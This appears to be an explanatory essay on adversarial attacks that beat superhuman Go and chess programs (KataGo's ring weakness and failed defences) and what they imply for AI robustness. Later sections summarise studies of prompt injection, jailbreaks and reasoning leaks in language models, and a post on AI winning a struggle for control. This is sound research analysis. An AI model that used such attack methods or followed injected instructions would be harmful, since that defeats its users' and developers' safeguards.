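| Protected | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unprotected | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unprotected | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unprotected | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. KataGo's loss rate against the trained opponent at ten million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58 to 84 per cent.

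The attacker is a weak Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats amateurs. A program that was stronger than KataGo overall would beat amateurs too, so the attacker must be exploiting something specific to KataGo. Letting the attacker search more than 600 visits per move didn't improve its results.

### The ring-shaped group

The attack works by getting KataGo to build a ring. As *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the research, explains, the attacker first forms a group that KataGo surrounds. The attacker then surrounds KataGo's stones from the outside. Here is a simplified example, with O for KataGo's stones, X for the attacker's and dots for empty points:

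```
X X X X X X X
X O O O O O X
X O X X X O X
X O X . X O X
X O X X X O X
X O O O O O .
X X X X X X X
```

The ring has 16 stones but only one liberty, the dot near the lower right corner. If the attacker moves next, it plays there and captures all 16. If KataGo moves next, it can save the ring by playing in the centre and capturing the inner group. The outer stones are safe because they have more liberties outside the part of the board drawn here.

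In the actual games the rings were larger, and KataGo had many chances to save them. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Searching more positions often gave the same wrong answer, as with a fortress in chess.

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error inside the network by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a gap in it. The network's internal signals were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few differed sharply in layer 26. A later version of KataGo, trained on ring positions, differed from the original in a similar way. This narrows down where the error arises but doesn't explain why it occurs.

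KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network had learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on larger groups. KataGo used a convolutional network, which mostly combines information from neighbouring points and so has to pass it along a group step by step. In a ring-shaped group, the information can travel back to where it started, so the network might count the same liberties more than once and rate the group as safe.

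### Other programs and human players

The researchers also tested the attacker against two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero, the Go program from which Leela Chess Zero was developed, and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally win no games against such programs. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because its search still modelled its opponent as KataGo.

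Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the strategy without a computer's help. On KGS, an online Go server, Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent. The strategy also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 search visits per move.

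Other players have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. The programs therefore share a general weakness that a person can learn to exploit, and the attack doesn't depend on a special sequence of moves or on the exact weights in KataGo's network.

### Two related attacks

Timbers and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate exploitability*, also trained an opponent in a similar way to beat a private copy of AlphaZero. The opponent won 90 per cent of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65 per cent when it had 800 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits was at least as strong as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. KataGo was therefore not the only strong program with this kind of vulnerability, though this result is weaker evidence that a clearly superhuman program can have it.

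Lan and colleagues (2022) changed the position instead of training an opponent. They added two moves to a game that barely altered KataGo's estimate, made with 800 search visits, of who was winning. With fewer than 50 visits, KataGo played badly in the changed position.

Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network takes recent moves as input, so the added moves falsely indicate that KataGo has just chosen a move that looks poor. An attacker who could dictate the opponent's moves would also have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Lan and colleagues' result shows that KataGo's judgement is fragile when it searches very little, but it gives an opponent no way to win a real game. The ring attack does, because it requires only legal moves by the attacker.

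### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu began using ring positions to start 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games. By May 2023, the original attacker had lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network, even when the network used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network using 4,096 visits per move.

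Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more training of this kind would be enough. The networks they tested, from December 2023 and May 2024, had received more than twice as much of it, and the share of self-play games starting from such positions had grown to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker's win rate fell to 0 per cent, but retraining the attacker brought it back to 92 per cent, using only 8 per cent of the computing power that had gone into the defence.

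The retrained attackers still used rings, with slight changes. One made the ring larger and more oblong. A person who knows how to defend against one of these rings can easily defend against the others, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately.

Another attacker exploited an error unrelated to rings. To prevent endless repetition, most Go rules forbid moves that recreate an earlier whole-board position. The attacker sets up a situation in which KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to take one back. Taking it back would repeat an earlier position, which is illegal, so some of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survive. The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives an input that marks such illegal moves, and because giving away the stones wouldn't help even without the rule.

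For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they first trained KataGo against the latest attacker until its results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. About 18 per cent of KataGo's training games were against the attacker, and the rest were self-play. KataGo soon beat each attacker it trained against in more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits, but the next attacker usually found another kind of ring that worked.

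After the ninth round, the researchers trained a new attacker that had never played any of the intermediate versions, and it also ended up using a ring. It won 81 per cent of games against the final KataGo at 512 visits, although its training used less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the defender's.

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which can pass information directly between any two points on the board. A convolutional network passes it from neighbour to neighbour, and if that is why rings confuse it, a transformer should do better. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it matched the best humans at 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

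The original attacker won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer at 512 visits, but after retraining it won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on an 11 by 11 board.

The next table shows how the attacks fared as the defenders searched more. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*, and the others from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits | Won by the attacker |
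|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | retrained, ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | same attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
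| Nine rounds | ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | retrained, ring | 65,536 | 78% |

More search always helped KataGo against a given attacker. The fresh attacker's win rate fell from 81 to 4 per cent when KataGo searched eight times as much. But the attacker from the ninth round still won 42 per cent of its games when KataGo searched 16 times as much again. Results against one attacker therefore don't show how much search a defender will need against the next.

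The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The attacker still won 72 per cent of games against the original, undefended network when KataGo used 10 million visits per move. The defended convolutional networks held attackers below that rate with far less search, and attackers needed more training to reach a given win rate against them.

### What the defences rule out

Each failed defence rules out a simple explanation. If KataGo had lost only because it never saw a ring in training, varied examples should have taught it the general idea, but it learned to handle the examples and not new variations. A defence with nine rounds of practice also failed, so it is unlikely that the first defence failed just because it stopped too early or used too few such games.

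Training KataGo on a much wider range of rings might still work. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them, so the supply of attacks was the main limit. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing ways to generate attacks with less computing power, then training against many more of them.

The transformer also failed, so convolution isn't a necessary cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since it does little to make a program explore unusual positions. But all their networks learned through self-play, so their experiments don't separate its effects from those of deep learning in general.

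Later work in Taiwan suggests that self-play isn't necessary for the error either. For *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks to imitate a million games by strong human players. They then had Wang and colleagues' original attacker play the networks from 24 positions that already contained rings. The attacker succeeded in 70 per cent of its games against the ordinary convolutional network.

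Strong human players seldom build such rings, so their games would contain few examples. A shortage of rings in the training data could therefore explain why both kinds of network failed. The two cases aren't exactly alike, though, because Ju and colleagues' network was small and began each game with the ring already on the board.

Ju and colleagues' second network alternated convolutional and transformer layers, and the attacker succeeded against it in only 24 per cent of games. The network was also much better at predicting which player would end up with the stones in the ring. The improvement is encouraging, but Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the attacker. Tseng and colleagues' transformer had also looked fairly safe until Tseng's team retrained the attacker against it.

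### KataGo since 2025

KataGo now uses transformers. According to its training log, the first official version to support them came out in July 2026, and its developers call the new networks stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The main training run began using them for self-play at the end of August. By mid-September the highest-rated network was a transformer, and the developers thought that training problems were still limiting the new networks.

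No one seems to have published a test of the ring attack on a KataGo network from after May 2024, so it isn't clear whether newer networks still have the weakness. Switching to transformers wouldn't show that it is gone, because Tseng and colleagues' transformer was also vulnerable. KataGo's ratings don't show this either, because they come from games between its own networks.

A July 2026 match provides better evidence of KataGo's ordinary strength. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favor. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he lost the first game and won the last by 11.5 points with calm play that focused on territory. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Shin said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two.

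The newspaper's description of the last game suggests that Shin won by playing good Go, with months of preparation and a head start. It mentions no rings or other tricks. Pelrine, by contrast, had beaten a KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start. The two results involve different versions and conditions, but they show that a program can be much weaker against someone who knows its weakness than it is in normal play.

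### Could the same attack work in chess?

Wang and colleagues attacked only Go programs. They acknowledge that such programs may be unusually vulnerable and recommend trying the method in other games. Tseng and colleagues also studied only Go, so neither study shows whether a trained opponent could beat a current version of Stockfish or Leela in full games.

The chess examples fall short of this. Nakamura beat Rybka in a very fast game, and Rybka was far weaker than today's engines. Fluri and colleagues' genetic algorithm constructed its positions directly, so nobody had to reach them in a game against Leela. An adversarial policy has to steer the game towards the error from the normal opening position.

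This is probably harder in chess, partly because a player weak enough to lose to amateurs has to survive until the trap is ready. In Go, such a player can fall behind in one part of the board and continue elsewhere, and the attacker's games could last well over 200 moves. In chess, a weak player soon loses pieces, and a strong engine can then force checkmate long before any elaborate plan succeeds.

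Exploiting an error also tends to gain more in Go than in chess. Capturing a ring transfers a large part of the board to the opponent, which is usually enough to decide the game. The most persistent chess errors involve fortresses, and a weak player who builds one normally gets only a draw. To win, the player also needs the engine to damage its own position, as Rybka did against Nakamura.

The training method would also be harder to use against Stockfish. The attacker in Go could predict KataGo's replies from its policy network, which took little compute. Stockfish has no policy network, so an attacker would have to run a search for each reply or train another network to imitate Stockfish's choices. When Wang and colleagues tried simulating KataGo's full search, the compute required rose in proportion to the number of visits KataGo used. Leela has a policy network, so it would suit the method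 better.

These arguments suggest that an attack would be harder but don't show that chess engines are safe. Go players had used KataGo as a practice partner and analysis tool since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weaknesses before they trained an opponent to look for them. Years of heavy use by chess players are therefore weak evidence that Leela has no similar weakness.

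## What the failures imply for other superhuman systems

Programs have been superhuman at chess and Go for longer than at most other tasks, so people cite their failures in arguments about AI systems in general. These arguments are about whether strength on average protects a system from serious errors, whether obvious errors make it less dangerous, and which errors more computation can fix.

### Average strength and the worst case

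Rare errors have little effect on a program's rating. Suppose a program makes a losing error in one game in 10,000 against ordinary opponents, too rarely to visibly change its rating. If one opponent learns to cause that error in every second game, the unchanged program will lose half its games against that opponent.

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether improving a system's average performance is enough to improve its worst-case performance. If it were, developers could make a system reliable just by making it stronger. The researchers chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was far stronger than any human, and self-play should already have exposed any weakness that was easy to find.

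This expectation had some theoretical support, since an idealised form of self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Earlier researchers had also argued that as players of games like Go get stronger, they fit more closely into a single ranking, so a player who beats a champion should also beat the people the champion beats. The attacker that beat KataGo but lost to amateurs didn't fit this ranking. Wang and colleagues conclude that if such a difficult target is vulnerable, many other systems probably are too.

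Tseng and colleagues give further reasons why Go systems should have been easy to defend. Attackers can only make legal moves, which limits the possible attacks. In many other fields, making a system resist attacks can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs, but Go has no such inherent trade-off. The defenders also knew which weakness to fix, and people can explain it to a beginner. Three defences still failed, so Tseng and colleagues warn developers in other fields not to rely on superhuman average performance and simple defences.

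One counterexample refutes the claim that superhuman strength guarantees good play in the worst case, but it can't show how common such weaknesses are in other fields. The argument that harder cases will have similar weaknesses also assumes that Go is an easy case, which may be wrong if training through self-play is a special handicap.

Image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures instead of self-play, provide some independent support. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) points out that classifiers beat humans on a standard image test almost a decade ago, yet changes too small for people to see still fool current ones. But Wang and colleagues note that these classifiers aren't consistently superhuman, so they aren't equivalent to KataGo as evidence about superhuman systems.

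### Errors that a beginner would see

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines a chess superintelligence as a program that understands the game better than all humans in all situations. Stockfish doesn't meet this definition because it scores fortresses like the one in the post as wins.

Stockfish would still beat any human. The post compares its rating of 3700 with the human record of 2882 and gives odds of about 100 to 1 in its favor against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. The Elo formula predicts roughly that for such a gap, but engine and human ratings aren't on the same scale. In November 2020, the engine Komodo beat Nakamura after starting two pawns down, which is better evidence.

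The post concludes that an AI system could also fail at some things people find easy and still defeat humanity in a struggle for control. Its example is a system that is better than humans at everything except ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI.

An error helps an opponent only if the opponent can bring it about and gains enough from it to make up for being weaker elsewhere. Nobody can force Stockfish into the Penrose position, so its wrong score there doesn't help a human player. The ring attack in Go meets both conditions, and Pelrine used it to beat a superhuman program. An obvious error is therefore no reason to think a system is harmless, but a way to provoke the error would give an opponent a real advantage.

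Provoking a single error may not be enough to win a match either. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo hadn't predicted. AlphaGo then made a mistake and lost, but it won the other four games.

The comparison with a struggle for control is much looser. Chess is a closed contest with fixed rules, and developers have spent decades making engines better at it. Whether a general system could overpower people depends on how good it is at whatever such a struggle would involve, which Stockfish's results can't show. The post removes one reason for dismissing the danger but gives no evidence of how large it is.

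Its account of why the error persists is also doubtful. It assumes Stockfish's contributors have almost certainly tried to fix the problem, because fortresses occur in real games. A commenter replies that the developers haven't focused on it, and thinks it wouldn't be very difficult to build a slightly weaker Stockfish without this fault. Crystal's results suggest this would be harder than the commenter thinks.

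### Which errors more reasoning repairs

In chess, a longer search corrects most pruning errors but usually does not change the score of a fortress. In Go, a longer search lowered the attackers' win rates against KataGo but did not make it safe. Researchers have looked for similar limits in *reasoning models*, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The length of this reasoning can be varied.

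Zaremba and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini models. In one task, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked block of text in which an attacker tried to make it answer 42. Attacks like this usually succeeded less often as the model reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. The researchers hadn't trained the models to resist these attacks.

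More reasoning made little difference when the rule was unclear. Attackers could reword a request for harmful information until answering it no longer clearly broke the model's rules. Zaremba and colleagues therefore claim only that extra reasoning helps a model apply a rule it already knows. Chess engines have a similar limit, because a deeper search can't correct a faulty evaluation function.

The researchers also asked 40 people to try to make o1-preview break its content rules. Attackers needed 11 attempts on average at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three settings in between. Extra reasoning made the model harder to attack but didn't stop the attacks.

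The benefit also holds only on average. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 per cent of cases where the model reasoned longest than in cases where it reasoned for a typical length. Zaremba and colleagues think the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops. Long reasoning in a particular case therefore doesn't show that the answer is reliable.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 12 open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*. They controlled the length of the reasoning directly, adding the word "Wait" when a model stopped too early and making it answer at once when it reached the limit. The table gives approximate results for individual models, with length measured in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

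| Test | Model | Resisted with 100 tokens | Resisted with 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore instructions hidden in a document | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
| Keep a password secret | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| Refuse harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |
| Keep hidden instructions out of the reasoning itself | R1-Qwen-14B | 90% | under 20% |

The last row has no counterpart in chess, where only the final move counts. If an attacker can read a model's reasoning, every extra step is another chance to reveal something. With a risk of at least $p$ at each step, the chance of at least one leak in $L$ steps is at least

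$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, this comes to 1 per cent after 100 steps and 80 per cent after 16,000. Wu and colleagues add that the practical harm depends on what the attacker wants. A password that appears in the reasoning is a leak, but a model that mentions a hidden instruction may still not follow it.

Extra reasoning may also help more on familiar inputs. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning improves a model's resistance to an attack more when the parts of the attack resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, models that were already fairly robust gained the most. Similarly, search helps a neural chess engine much more when the network's value estimates are roughly right to begin with.

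Reasoning for longer can even lower accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) used new tasks to show this, because models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned. Ordinary tests can therefore fail to reveal this problem, much as games between near-identical engines fail to reveal that both misjudge fortresses.

### Larger models

A larger model also uses more computation for each answer, but its main advantage is what it can learn in training. The effect of size on robustness is uneven too. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models were not consistently harder to attack unless developers had trained them against attacks. With that training, larger models often resisted a new kind of attack better than smaller ones did. But when attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker still gained.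 *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) likewise reports that larger models take more effort to attack, without an equal gain in robustness.

The benefit of model size depends on the type of error. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) examined how models cope with faults in a chain of reasoning. For arithmetic mistakes, the robustness score rose from about 0.4 in the smallest models to between 0.8 and 0.9 in those with more than 500 billion parameters. For unnecessary steps, size made almost no difference because even small models handled them well.

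Other errors persist in larger models. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) tested whether 112 models that accept images recognise that a physical quantity has stayed the same. Size explained only 2 per cent of the variation in their scores. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compared small and large models on 13 spatial tasks. Accuracy rose clearly with size on about half of the tasks and much less on the rest. This split was largely the same whether or not the models reasoned before answering.

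Robustness to distracting text can also level off as models grow. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), it improved with size within one family of models, but the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters did almost equally well. These studies suggest that neither more reasoning nor a larger model removes every kind of error, but none of them shows what happens in a system that is superhuman at the task.

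### Are board games a special case?

Game programs could be more fragile than general AI systems. KataGo learned mainly by playing itself, while a language model learns from text written by a huge number of people, including explanations of fortresses and ring attacks. A model with access to tools could also pass a chess position to an engine or write a program to check its answer.

Attackers in the Go experiments also had an advantage because KataGo's network stayed fixed while they trained. A company that runs a language model can watch for attacks, block them and retrain the model. These are good reasons not to apply a win rate from Go to a language model.

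They aren't good evidence that general systems are safe, however. Tools give attackers new opportunities, such as planting instructions on a web page that the model reads. Wu and colleagues point out that a model that uses tools while it reasons may take a harmful action before it reaches its final answer. Someone attacking a language model can also write almost anything, whereas KataGo's opponent could only place a stone or pass.

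Correcting a system in use also requires somebody to notice its errors. Chess makes this unusually easy because its rules are exact. A tablebase or a forced checkmate can prove an engine wrong, and anyone can test a suspected fortress by playing on until the fifty-move rule applies. In other fields, a system may give better answers than any available expert, so nobody can tell which answers are wrong. Software engineers call this the *oracle problem*.

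If people can't agree on what counts as an error, they can't reliably count errors or train a model to avoid them. Zaremba and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem. It was easy to decide whether a model had answered 42, but human reviewers often disagreed about whether a response was harmful.

Even a known error can be hard to correct fully, as KataGo's training on ring positions showed. The Go and chess failures may look exceptional partly because people could find and check them. In a field with few known failures, systems might make few errors, or people might have no good way to detect them.

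### Language models as chess evaluators

Hu and colleagues gave six language models the same kind of consistency checks that others had used on chess engines, and asked the models for evaluations in centipawns.

The hardest test used 500 positions without pawns, each turned by 180 degrees, which shouldn't change the score. The best model's scores for the original and turned positions were within 300 centipawns of each other in only 10.6 per cent of pairs, and the worst model's in 1.6 per cent. This was a generous limit, since 300 centipawns is about the value of a bishop or knight.

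Much of the trouble came from misreading the position. The models declined to score 1,367 of the rotated positions, compared with 355 of the originals. In 818 of those refusals, they said one side had more than one king, although every position had one king of each colour. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned FEN in its usual form, with Black's pieces listed first and White's last. Rotation usually reverses that order.

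The models did better on the other checks, but they still made many errors. In the next table, the second column gives the average difference from Stockfish's score, excluding answers that claimed a forced mate. The third gives the share of pairs, excluding mate claims and refusals, whose scores differed by more than 300 centipawns after a colour swap, a left-right reflection or a change from FEN to plain English. The last column shows how often each model refused to score an illegal position, as instructed.

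| Model | Average difference from Stockfish, in pawns | Inconsistent pairs | Illegal positions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.3 | 13.0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.6 | 17.2% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 3.9 | 16.5% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4.4 | 14.2% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.0 | 39.6% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.4 | 40.9% | 55.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the least accurate models at evaluating positions but the best at rejecting illegal ones. Accuracy on ordinary inputs therefore didn't predict how well a model handled invalid ones.

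In the study, these models' scores depended heavily on how a position was written. The results can't show how a superhuman system fails, because language models of that period were weak chess players. The strongest model tested in *LLM CHESS* (2025), o3 at its low reasoning setting, reached an estimated rating of about 758, far below master level.

The set-up may also have made the models look worse than they are. Five of the six answered without reasoning first. The rotated positions came from playing random moves and then removing all the pawns, so they were strange even before rotation. In 223 pairs, the original position had castling rights that the rotated one lacked, so the two were only approximately equal.

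Newer language models play chess better, but they still play poorly in unfamiliar positions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro solved far more puzzles than earlier models in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026). *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that GPT models played worse as positions became less familiar, and that at least 70 per cent of their moves in the least familiar positions were illegal.

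*Game Arena* (2026) compared ten models available in February 2026 by having them play one another. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were the strongest and tended to build an advantage gradually. The models could retry after an illegal move, so the results partly hide these errors, though the paper counted retries separately.

The closest newer test to the rotation experiment is *TsuGO* (2026), which gave models Go problems about whether a group of stones can survive. On average, their answers matched those to the original problems in 60.0 per cent of cases after a 180-degree rotation, 64.4 per cent after a reflection and 77.8 per cent after a colour swap. These figures aren't comparable with the 10.6 per cent in chess, because the models were choosing a move instead of estimating a score. But they show that sensitivity to how a position is presented isn't limited to chess or to the six models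 that Hu and colleagues tested.
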